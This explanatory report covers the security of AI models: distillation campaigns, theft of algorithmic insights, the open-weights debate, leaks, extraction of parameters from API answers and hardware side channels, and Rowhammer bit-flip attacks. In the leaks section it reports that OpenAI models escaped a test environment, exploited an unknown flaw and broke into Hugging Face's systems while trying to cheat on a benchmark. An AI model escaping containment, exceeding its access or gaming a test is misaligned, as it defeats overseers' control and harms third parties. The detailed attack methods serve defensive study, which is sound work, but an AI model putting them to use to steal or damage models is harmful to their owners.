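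Anthropic's evidence is more specific than either government's. Anthropic traced the campaigns through technical records, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't inspect the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but its accounts are detailed enough to make some large-scale distillation very likely. It is harder to tell how much the distillation helped. Denain and Wu note that GLM-5, a Z.ai model, often identifies itself as Claude, but they put little weight on this because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

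### What distillation leaves behind

A student model has its own parameters and architecture, so its developer can't probe the teacher's parameters for memorised text. The developer also needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it.

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. But an intruder who got into a server holding their parameters could copy those models too.

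The teacher's owner can also make the model harder to copy from its outputs, but can't spoil a set of parameters that a thief already has. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to models that its staff thought were less well protected.

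Anthropic says that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student, and its research suggests that dangerous abilities can, which would make distillation close to theft in this respect. The research found that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber attacks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability is useful for almost everything.

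Distillation also gets the student close to the teacher's level. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones but not level with them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was blunter, saying in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) that the Chinese "can never get ahead" this way. His claim is probably too strong, because a company can distil several teachers, each for what it does best, and then improve the student with its own reinforcement learning. The student is therefore not strictly limited to the level of any one teacher.

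So a company that would be content with a model a few months behind the best is better off using distillation than stealing parameters. Distillation needs no hacker or bribed employee, and the penalty so far has mostly been a banned account. Theft is better only for someone who wants that exact model, an unreleased one, or the text stored inside the model.

### Stealing the methods instead

A rival can also try to steal the knowledge of how to build such models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They found these insights harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and the most valuable ones can be very short. Experts at the researchers' workshop thought that someone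 could learn the transformer's core attention mechanism by overhearing a phone call.

The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights. Its 20 experts rated the ones that exploit people, such as getting a talkative employee to reveal them, as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can be applied to every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before its inventors published it would have gained no model, but could have improved every language model it later trained.

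Spending on research suggests how much such knowledge might be worth. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with what they spent on the final training runs of the models they released:

| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
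| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. OpenAI's total has since grown to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of this money buys knowledge of what works, and a competitor who gets that knowledge can skip many of the experiments. A company that copies others should therefore spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

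A stolen training recipe is of little use without chips, data and skilled engineers, although a thief who lacks them may be able to sell it. For a wealthy company or state that already trains large models, stolen methods may well be worth more than any single set of weights. A criminal group would be better off with the weights, because it can use them as they are. A thief can also learn some of the training methods from the weights.

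This weakens the claim that parameters are the most important thing to protect. RAND's 2024 study focused on weights partly because they combine the results of all the other investments, but also because they are easier to defend than ideas or training data. Ease of defense is a good reason to start with weights, but it isn't evidence of which asset is worth most.

### The case for giving parameters away

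Many developers publish their parameters and think more developers should. The open-weights letter of 24 July 2026 followed reports that the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models. It had 25 signatories at first, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, soon signed too. By the time Anthropic replied on 27 July, 77 organisations had signed, according to PPC Land (2026), and a version from August lists more than 250.

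The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without paying to train one, and that they keep a few large developers from dominating the market. Customers can adapt a model to their needs without depending on its supplier. They can also keep their data private, an advantage NTIA had already noted in 2024. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone.

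The letter also makes a security argument. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to find and fix weaknesses first. Outsiders can examine an open model and report its flaws, while a closed model can fail or be broken into without anyone outside noticing. If an economy relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter and says Anthropic has never called for a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and his main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with ordinary materials, while vaccines and treatments take years to develop, produce and distribute. He wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable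 model, open or closed.

Both sides could be right about different fields. A software company can often fix a flaw in its own product within days of finding it, so equal access may well favour defenders in software. Nobody can protect a population against a new virus that fast. A developer can test what a model is able to do before releasing it, and that is a good part of what the developer needs to know, since the release can't be undone. It is harder to tell from testing whether attackers or defenders will make better use of the model.

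Supporting openness is compatible with opposing theft. A developer who publishes a model can first remove private material from the training data, test the model, and hold it back if the results are alarming, but a thief takes that decision away. The letter does, however, undermine the idea that parameters need secrecy simply because they are parameters. RAND's study likewise excludes models whose weights are not critical, and RAND sees no point in securing individual copies of a model that is already public.

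### How quickly a secret loses value

Open-weight models also limit how long a stolen model stays valuable. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described it as approaching the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Someone who steals today's best model therefore takes a considerable risk to gain a lead of some months over someone who waits and downloads a similar one for free.

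Improvements in training methods also reduce the value of existing parameters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If the trend continued, the cost of matching a model that took $400 million of computing would halve three times in two years, to $50 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

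A few months can still matter a great deal. The strongest closed models are good at finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. A government with such a model to itself could do a lot of damage before everyone else caught up. A thief with lasting access could also keep up by stealing each new model as it appears.

A model can stay dangerous after it loses most of its commercial value. It is worth little to a competitor once a better one is free, but it can still help with a biological attack until someone builds a defence against that attack. Any private text in the parameters, such as a patient's letter, will also be as sensitive in three years as it is now.

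If Amodei is right that distillation is much of the reason Chinese models follow American ones so closely, blocking it would widen the gap of less than a year, and stolen weights would keep their value for longer. A developer that blocked distillation would therefore make its servers a more attractive target.

### Known leaks and what they don't show

RAND reported in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked in one certain case, Meta's LLaMA, and arguably in a second, a model from Mistral. Meta had offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the files publicly online. Meta could not get them back, and it published the next version of the model openly a few months later. The Mistral leak became known in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had posted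 a compressed copy of an older model.

Both leaks support the premise that a developer can't recall a copy. They are weaker evidence about break-ins, because the files apparently came from people who had permission to use them. A developer that never hands out its parameters prevents leaks by outside recipients, though its own staff can still take them.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in a more recent incident, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They were trying to cheat on a benchmark, not steal parameters, but Hugging Face's business is storing model files.

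Neither these incidents nor the distillation campaigns, which copied answers, involved an outside attacker taking a closed frontier model from its developer. Such a theft could have happened without becoming public, because a state using a stolen model in secret would have no reason to announce it and the developer might never find out. RAND bases its view of the threat on successful attacks against other kinds of digital systems and on interviews with 32 experts, some of them from national security agencies. This is reasonable evidence that a capable attacker could steal a frontier model, but it doesn't show that any attacker has done so.

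## Recovering parameters from a model's answers and from its hardware

An outsider can also try to calculate a model's parameters, rather than copy its behaviour through distillation or steal its files in a break-in. The parameters affect every answer the model gives, as well as the power its hardware draws and the radio waves the hardware emits. Researchers have recovered parameters from both answers and hardware measurements, but almost always from models much smaller than commercial ones.

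### Exact values, equivalents and imitations

An attacker could hope for any of three results:

- Exact values are the same numbers as in the developer's file.
- An equivalent set has different numbers but computes the same function. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, define this strictly: the copy must give the same raw output as the original for every possible input.
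- An imitation gives similar answers on the inputs the attacker cares about, which is all that distillation aims for.

An attacker can't recover the exact values from answers alone, because many sets of values produce identical answers. For example, doubling hidden unit 2's weights and bias and halving its output weight left every answer of the nine-parameter network unchanged. The same is true for any positive factor, so there are infinitely many equivalent sets. A negative factor can change the answers. For the input (4, 1), multiplying hidden unit 1's weights and bias by −1 turns its total from 1 into −1, which ReLU replaces with 0, and the answer drops from 13 to 11.

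The order of the units is arbitrary too. A layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion possible orders, and nobody can tell from the model's answers which one the developer's file uses.

A thief loses very little by having an equivalent set of parameters instead of the original. The equivalent set assigns the same probability to every passage of text, for instance, so the thief can test it for memorised documents just as well.

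How much an attacker can learn depends on what the service returns. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) list five possibilities in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*: the top label alone, the top label with its probability, the top few labels with their probabilities, all the probabilities, and the raw scores. Raw scores reveal the most and the top label alone reveals the least. A label chosen from ten carries at most about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10). Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that labels also leave more sets of parameters indistinguishable, because doubling every score or adding 5 to all of them doesn't change which one is highest.

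### Why a language model's last layer is exposed

Nothing comes after a language model's last layer, the unembedding matrix, except a fixed formula that turns scores into probabilities. The layer computes

z = Wh

where h is the list of hidden values for the current token, W is the matrix, and z is the list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 small turns 768 hidden values into 50,257 scores. With so many scores coming from so few values, the scores can't vary independently, and the way they vary together gives the layer away.

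Take a model with a vocabulary of five words and only two hidden values:

| Word | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| rain | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| wind | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| snow | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| fog | −1, 3 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

An outsider sees only the three columns of scores. Column C is twice column B minus column A, and the scores for any further prompt will also be a mixture of A and B. Because A and B are independent and every other column is a mixture of them, the collection has rank 2. The rank is the number of hidden values, so the outsider has learned the model's width.

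Columns A and B also form a five-by-two table that can replace W. Multiplying this table by (1, 0) gives the scores for prompt A, and multiplying it by (−1, 2) gives those for prompt C. The table equals W times a two-by-two matrix of the hidden values for A and B. The outsider never sees that matrix, and so knows W only up to a change of coordinates.

In a real model, rounding errors make every list slightly independent of the others, so an attacker counts only the directions in which the lists vary substantially. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, that count stops rising at 2,048 no matter how many more prompts the attacker tries. For GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, the count is 757 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

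### Two OpenAI matrices for under $20

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to take precise parameters from a commercial language model in this way. No service they knew of returned the full list of scores, but OpenAI's showed customers the probabilities of the top five tokens and let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used many such queries to rebuild the whole list.

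With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the complete output matrices of ada and babbage, two models OpenAI has since retired, for less than $20. OpenAI confirmed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048, which had not been public. Allowing for the unknown change of coordinates, the recovered weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.001 on average. The researchers also used the method to find the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but left it out of the paper at OpenAI's request. They did not extract that model's output matrix, which they estimated would have cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version.

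Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. In gpt-oss-120b, the embedding and unembedding together hold only 1% of the parameters, so a thief who recovered the last layer would lack nearly all of them. The width is probably more useful to a competitor than the layer's weights, since it gives a clue to the size of the whole model.

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The paper reports that the attack became harder or more expensive, but doesn't say exactly what each company did. Its suggested defenses include replacing the score adjustment with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities. Refusing those requests would alone make the attack about ten times as expensive, but wouldn't stop it, because the researchers could also rebuild the scores without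 seeing any probabilities, by watching which token came first as they adjusted the scores.

### What stays hidden

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains how much of W remains unknown after such an attack. A transformer normalises h just before the last layer, which gives it a fixed length. If h had only two values, it would always lie on a circle, which W would stretch into an ellipse. An attacker who fits the ellipse to the scores can narrow the unknown change of coordinates to a rotation. For a width of 1,024, this cuts the unknown numbers from about a million to about half a million.

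A thief can't recover the rotation itself from any number of answers, because rotating W one way and every h the other way leaves all the scores the same. This is another case of equivalent parameters, and the thief could use either version.

Khilar also tested a possible defence, adding random noise to the scores, on a toy model with 64 hidden values. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still found the right width when the noise was as large as the scores. A provider could therefore add noise to make the recovered weights less accurate, with some loss in the quality of its answers, but an attacker could still learn the width.

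Layers below the last are harder for an attacker to recover. In a second toy network, the inputs varied in only 8 independent ways, and 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could take different values without changing any output. Khilar says this is why the attack stops after one layer. It explains why nobody could recover those exact weights, but a thief who wants a working copy doesn't need them, because their exact values don't affect the output. The bigger obstacle to an equivalent copy is that the lower layers are not linear, which is why Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack through them.

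### How a ReLU network reveals its weights

In small networks that use ReLU, researchers can recover the parameters of the lower layers from the model's answers. A ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off and a weighted sum of its inputs when it is on. As long as no unit switches, the network's answer changes at a constant rate as an input changes. When a unit switches on, that rate jumps by an amount that depends on the unit's weights.

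The nine-parameter network is small enough to show the whole idea. Hold input 2 at 2 and vary input 1:

| Input 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 20.5 |

The answer is flat at first, then rises by 3 per step from 0 to 4 and by 4 per step after that. So one hidden unit switches on at the input (0, 2) and the other at (4, 2).

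At (0, 2), the slope jumps by 3 along input 1 and by 1.5 along input 2, so the unit's weights must be in the ratio 2 to 1. With weights of 2 and 1, its bias must be −2, because the unit's total is zero at the switching point: 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 − 2 = 0. At (4, 2), the jumps are 1 and −2, which give weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.

A few known answers then determine the output weights, 1.5 and 1, and the output bias, 0.5. Of the copy's nine numbers, only the output bias and the zero match the original's, yet the copy is equivalent. For the input (4, 1), it computes 1.5 × 7 + 1 × 2 + 0.5 = 13, the same answer as the original, whereas the student in the earlier distillation example gave 11.

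The signs of a unit's weights and bias are harder to recover in a deep network than in this one. A unit with weights 2 and 1 and a bias of −2 switches at the same inputs as a unit with weights −2 and −1 and a bias of 2, but is on where the other is off. In this network, the flat stretch shows which side is off. In a deep network, many other units are active on both sides, and much of the research has gone into finding the right sign for each unit.

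Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can use its activations as the inputs to the second and repeat the same reasoning layer by layer. Researchers call this cryptanalytic extraction because it treats the parameters like the secret key of a cipher. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 2020 paper on networks that return raw scores in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. Researchers later made the method much faster and, by 2026, had used it to extract deep trained networks from start to finish.

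### When only the label is visible

Many services return only a label, such as "cat" or "dog", which hides the slopes. The attacker can still look for the boundary where the label changes. This boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a hidden unit switches, so the attacker can use the bends instead of the jumps in slope.

Ito, Miura and Todo reported the most complete result of this kind in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026). They extracted four networks trained to classify small pictures of handwritten digits or clothing, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. Their method recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never active. The copies chose the same label as the originals for 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs.

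Ito and colleagues mainly improved how the attack finds the signs. An earlier method followed the boundary outwards from between 100 and 1,000 bends per unit, which took many extra queries. Their method compares the angles of the boundary on the two sides of each bend, and it needs about 50 bends per unit, which the attack has already collected for other purposes. On a wider network, with five hidden layers of 128 units, the comparison gave the right sign for 506 of the 510 units tested, although the researchers supplied the other information about that network themselves.

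Recovering the parameters of such small models takes an enormous number of queries. A network with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion, and one with six took about 106 billion, although the larger network has only 14,090 parameters. At a thousand queries per second, 106 billion would take more than three years. By comparison, Anthropic detected distillation campaigns totaling about 190 million exchanges.

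Biswas and colleagues explain that high agreement doesn't prove an attacker has found the parameters, because two quite different networks can agree on a test set. Ito and colleagues avoid this problem by also comparing the weights directly. After allowing for order and scale, the direction of each unit's weights was off by less than one part in 100,000. Biswas and colleagues' copies were much worse on a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten classes. Copies of two networks agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of pictures, even though parts of the method had direct access to the originals' parameters and activations.

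Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, attacked a network with four hidden layers of 64 units using only the labels it output. They recovered, up to sign, the weights of the first two layers but of only 26 of the 64 units in the third. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an image network, in under 13 hours with about 2 billion queries. A convolutional layer applies the same small table of weights across an image, so every position gives the attacker another chance to measure those weights.

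### How far the method reaches

Most of this research assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture, but that assumption is becoming less important. Shen and colleagues recovered the number of layers and their widths along with the parameters of small ReLU networks. Their method guesses a layer's width and then recovers the next layer. If the guess is too high, the next layer's recovered weights end in a row of zeros, one for each unit that doesn't exist. Liu, Ma and colleagues did something similar for small convolutional networks, which have more unknowns, such as the kernel size. Keeping the architecture secret therefore no longer reliably protects a small network's parameters.

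Precision is a more serious limit. The attacks measure tiny changes in the output and are generally designed for networks that calculate with 64 bits per number. Deployed models often use 16 bits or fewer, and rounding then removes many of these changes.

The method also depends on the type of network. Chen, Dong and colleagues extended it to PReLU units, which multiply negative totals by a trained slope instead of replacing them with zero, but those still have a sharp bend at zero. Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons in 2024 why such attacks don't work on commercial language models:

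- The input is a series of tokens, and no one can increase a token by a thousandth.
- Many language models use smooth activation functions, which have no switching point.
- Attention, normalisation and skip connections don't fit the method.
- The models are orders of magnitude larger.
- The services return scores with limited precision.

Work published since then has not much weakened any of these reasons. GPT-2 small, a tiny language model by current standards, has almost 9,000 times as many parameters as the largest network that Ito and colleagues extracted.

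### Attempts to block extraction

Rounding the output is meant to hide the very small differences that the original attack relied on, but researchers who tested this defence found that an attacker can compensate by comparing inputs that are further apart. Returning only labels is in effect the most extreme form of rounding, and label-only attacks still work on small networks.

A defence called TraintoDefend, presented at NeurIPS 2025, changes the training instead. It adds a penalty that pushes pairs of units towards similar weights, to try to make them switch on together. An attacker who measured a jump in slope would then see a mixture of both units' weights. Its developers reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

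The defence lasted about a year before Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke it in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. They noticed that units with similar weights can switch on at different points. For example, suppose two units both have weights of 1 and 0.5, but their biases are −1 and −1.2. With input 2 held at 2, the first switches on when input 1 reaches 0 and the second when it reaches 0.2, so an attacker can examine the two points separately. The existing attack had measured the weights correctly but failed later, when it sorted the measurements by unit and put similar units in the same group. A stricter sorting rule raised recovery of the protected layer from 0% to 100% in all six networks they tested.

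Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker with unlimited queries, full numerical outputs, and no rate limits or monitoring to contend with. Those ordinary measures look more promising than TraintoDefend because extraction takes so many queries, but they don't protect a model that runs on a device the attacker owns.

### Power use and radio emissions

A chip uses a little energy whenever a stored bit changes. Replacing the number 3 (011 in binary) with 4 (100) changes three bits, while replacing it with 2 (010) changes only one. The power a chip draws, and the electromagnetic waves it gives off as a result, therefore depend slightly on the numbers it is processing. Security researchers call such an unintended source of information a side channel, and have used side channels to steal keys from smart cards since the 1990s.

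To find a weight this way, an attacker records the chip while it processes many known inputs. For each value the weight might have, the attacker predicts how many bits would change on each input. The value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably the right one. Once the attacker knows that weight, they can predict the next partial sum and so look for the next weight.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, read weights from a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, by holding an electromagnetic probe close to the chip while it ran a two-layer image network with 8-bit weights. Earlier work had read weights only from a GPU's general-purpose cores, but *Kraken* read them from the Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in current models. A GPU works on many numbers at once, which normally hides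 the signal from any one of them. The researchers exploited this parallelism by predicting the energy use of a whole group of 32 parallel calculations and combining many results that depend on the same weight.

Horvath and colleagues also picked up signals from a desktop graphics card running a language model, from a metre away and through glass. They present this as an exploratory study of whether information about the weights leaks at that distance, and it falls far short of copying a model.

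### Why models are harder to read than ciphers

Three of the researchers who worked on Kraken also worked on a much more sceptical study, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026). It notes that physical attacks had recovered only a few weights, usually from the first layers, or had assumed, as Kraken did, that the attacker already knew the earlier weights. The researchers simulated an attack on whole trained networks and gave the attacker noise-free recordings, each covering one run of the model.

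| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | – | – | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | About 5,000, for a working copy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | About 20,000, for a working copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, so depth seems to matter far more than size. The number of recordings grew exponentially with depth. Even 150,000 perfect recordings of the small image network were not enough to recover the exact value of every weight.

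Rounding causes much of the trouble. A 16-bit number between 8 and 16 can only take values about 0.008 apart. If a running total stands at 8 and the next product is 0.002 or 0.003, the total stays at 8 and the chip does the same thing in both cases, so the attacker can't tell from that run which weight produced the product. Later layers are also harder to recover, because a classifier gradually discards the differences between its inputs. The numbers in those layers vary less, which gives the attacker less to compare. Using real photographs instead of random inputs helped with this.

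Rounding also limits the harm from a wrong guess. An error in the last digit of a weight often disappears in rounding after a few additions, so a working copy took far fewer recordings than an exact one. With 5,000 recordings, the copy of the small network was about as accurate as the original, which classifies 84.45% of its test pictures correctly.

The attack recovers far fewer weights when the recordings are noisy. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level from an earlier physical experiment. At that level, 12.24 million recordings of EfficientNet-B0, a trained image network, gave the right value for only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second. They conclude that better probes and more recordings probably won't be enough to copy a full model, and that attackers would need new techniques. If the difficulty grows exponentially with depth, GPT-3, which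 has 96 transformer layers, would be far out of reach.

The study simulated only 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, and Qaiss and colleagues say that models using whole numbers may be easier to attack. This gap matters for small devices because manufacturers often compress models to 8-bit whole-number weights to fit them on cheap hardware. Kraken's target had such weights, each of which can take only 256 values.

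### Which systems are at risk

The owner of a smart camera, a drone or a car with a built-in model can open the case, place a probe on the chip and record its signals for weeks. The manufacturer can't limit the number of queries or even detect them. Hardware isolation can keep other programs from reading the parameters, but it doesn't by itself stop the chip from giving off signals. These devices also tend to run small image networks, the kind whose parameters researchers have had most success recovering.

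An attacker can benefit from recovering only part of a model. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers that their simulated attack had recovered and trained the rest from scratch. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer labelled images they needed to match the original model's accuracy. A company that ships a model on a device may therefore save a competitor some of the cost of training, even if the later layers stay secret.

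A model fine-tuned from a public base may be more exposed than its size suggests. Horvath and colleagues note that if a company has fine-tuned an open model with LoRA, an attacker needs to recover only the adapter. The attacker already knows the original weights, which removes some of the uncertainty that builds up from layer to layer in Qaiss and colleagues' simulation. Nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack on a complete adapter.

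For a large language model in a guarded data centre, neither querying the model nor measuring its hardware currently gives a thief anything close to a usable copy. The attacker can't get a probe near the chips, and queries reveal at most the last layer, if the provider returns enough detail about the model's scores. The provider can reduce that risk by returning less detail. A camera maker can't keep attackers away from the chips in the same way, because its customers have the hardware.

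## Damaging a model by changing single bits

An attacker who can't read a model's parameters may still be able to damage them. A computer stores each parameter as a short string of bits, and a fault or an attack can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Most flips have no noticeable effect on the model, but a single one can make it useless. The harm depends partly on what the flipped bit represents.

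### How bits represent a parameter

Many models store their parameters as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the fraction:

value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1,024)

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses the number 0.5 to show how much one bit can matter. The sign bit of 0.5 is 0, the exponent bits are 01110 (binary for 14) and the fraction bits are all 0, so the value is 2⁻¹ × 1. If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent bits become 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

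In the nine-parameter network, hidden unit 2's weight on input 2 is 0.5. Flipping different bits of that weight has very different effects on the answer for (1, 2):

| Bit flipped | New weight | Answer for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.5005 | 3.503 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 | 5 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 | 6.5 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.002 | 0.512 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 0.5 |
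| First exponent bit | 32,768 | 196,608.5 |

The last answer is correct only if the processor calculates in a format wider than 16 bits. The largest finite 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504, so a processor that used 16 bits throughout would get infinity. The other 15 possible flips leave the weight between −0.5 and 1.

The first exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2, which includes most weights in a trained network. Turning that 0 into a 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, or produces infinity or an invalid value if the weight was between 1 and 2. The jump is larger in bfloat16, a format common in language models that has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The same flip in bfloat16 turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

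Compressed models often store a weight as an 8-bit integer and multiply it by a scale. The eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 5 is 00000101. Flipping the first bit adds −128, which turns 5 into −123. With a scale of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.05 to −1.23. That is a big change, but no flip can take the integer outside −128 to 127. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, note that attackers therefore typically need more flips against 8-bit models.

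### Why most flips are harmless

As with pruning, the immediate effect of changing a weight is the size of the change multiplied by the activation the weight acts on. Most flips make a small change to a weight that acts on an ordinary activation. A flip is dangerous if it changes a weight enormously, or if it moderately changes a weight that acts on an unusually large activation.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often random faults ruin OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. In each of 500 trials, they flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits at random, or roughly 200,000 bits. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials. In 26 trials it rose above 100, which they counted as catastrophic, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

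Liu and Chen then took some of the catastrophic trials apart, replaying the flips separately, and found single flips that could wreck the model without any help from the others. The bits they traced belonged to weights that act on the same channel, number 706. Its activation reaches about 6, while those of the surrounding channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of these weights does some 30 times as much damage as the same error next door. (Super weights also act on extreme activations.)

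If a single bit caused each of the 26 collapses, a random flip has about a 1 in 4 million chance of ruining this model. A stray flip, such as one caused by cosmic radiation, is therefore very unlikely to do visible harm to such a model. An attacker needs a better chance than that, and can get it either by choosing which bit to flip or by attacking a number format in which more of the bits are dangerous.

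### How Rowhammer flips bits

Main memory and GPU memory hold each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory restores every row many times a second. To read a cell, the memory must activate its whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows nearby. Rowhammer is an attack that activates a row so many times before the memory restores the neighbouring rows that a cell in one of them loses or gains enough charge to flip its bit. The attacker's program accesses only its own memory, but the flipped bit may belong to somebody else.

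Researchers demonstrated the effect systematically in 2014. Manufacturers responded with memory that tracks heavily used rows and restores their neighbours early, but attackers then used decoy rows to overwhelm the tracking. *TFL* reports that the first attack on DDR5, the newest generation of ordinary computer memory, worked on only one of ten modules, but a later one was reliable.

### One flip on a graphics card

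*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to make Rowhammer work on a separate graphics card, the A6000, an Nvidia workstation GPU that customers can also rent in the cloud. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of a nearby row between refreshes, and the researchers found eight flips in the four banks (sections of memory) they tested.

Eight flips were enough to ruin five well-known image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The researchers knew which memory cells were weak, and they shifted the model to a random position in memory before each attempt so that a weak cell held part of a different weight every time. They did not choose which weight to hit. They made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and reported the most damaging one. The models' accuracy fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less. The paper reports drops of 56% to 80%,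 which are percentage points. In relative terms, every model lost more than 99% of its accuracy.

Those results come from weak cells that lined up with the first exponent bit. Two other cells lined up with fraction bits, and in 50 attempts neither lowered any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. With one of the cells that lined up with the exponent bit, the models had lost on average a fifth of their accuracy after two attempts and over 99% after eight. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which almost half of all weights were vulnerable to this kind of flip. The attacker needs a weak cell in the right position but doesn't need to know the weights.

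The attack also needs conditions that a careful operator can avoid:

- The attacker's program has to take turns with the model on the same GPU and share its memory banks. Nvidia offers modes that give each customer a separate part of the memory or a whole GPU, and either one blocks the attack.
- The victim's software has to use a memory manager that immediately reuses memory another program has released.
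- Error correction has to be off. This was the default on the A6000, because error correction takes up memory and slows the GPU down.

The researchers got no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. On the A6000, none of the flips fell on the first exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so they did no serious damage to models in that format.

Nvidia's response in July 2025, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, was to urge customers to turn error correction on.

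### Error correction and its limits

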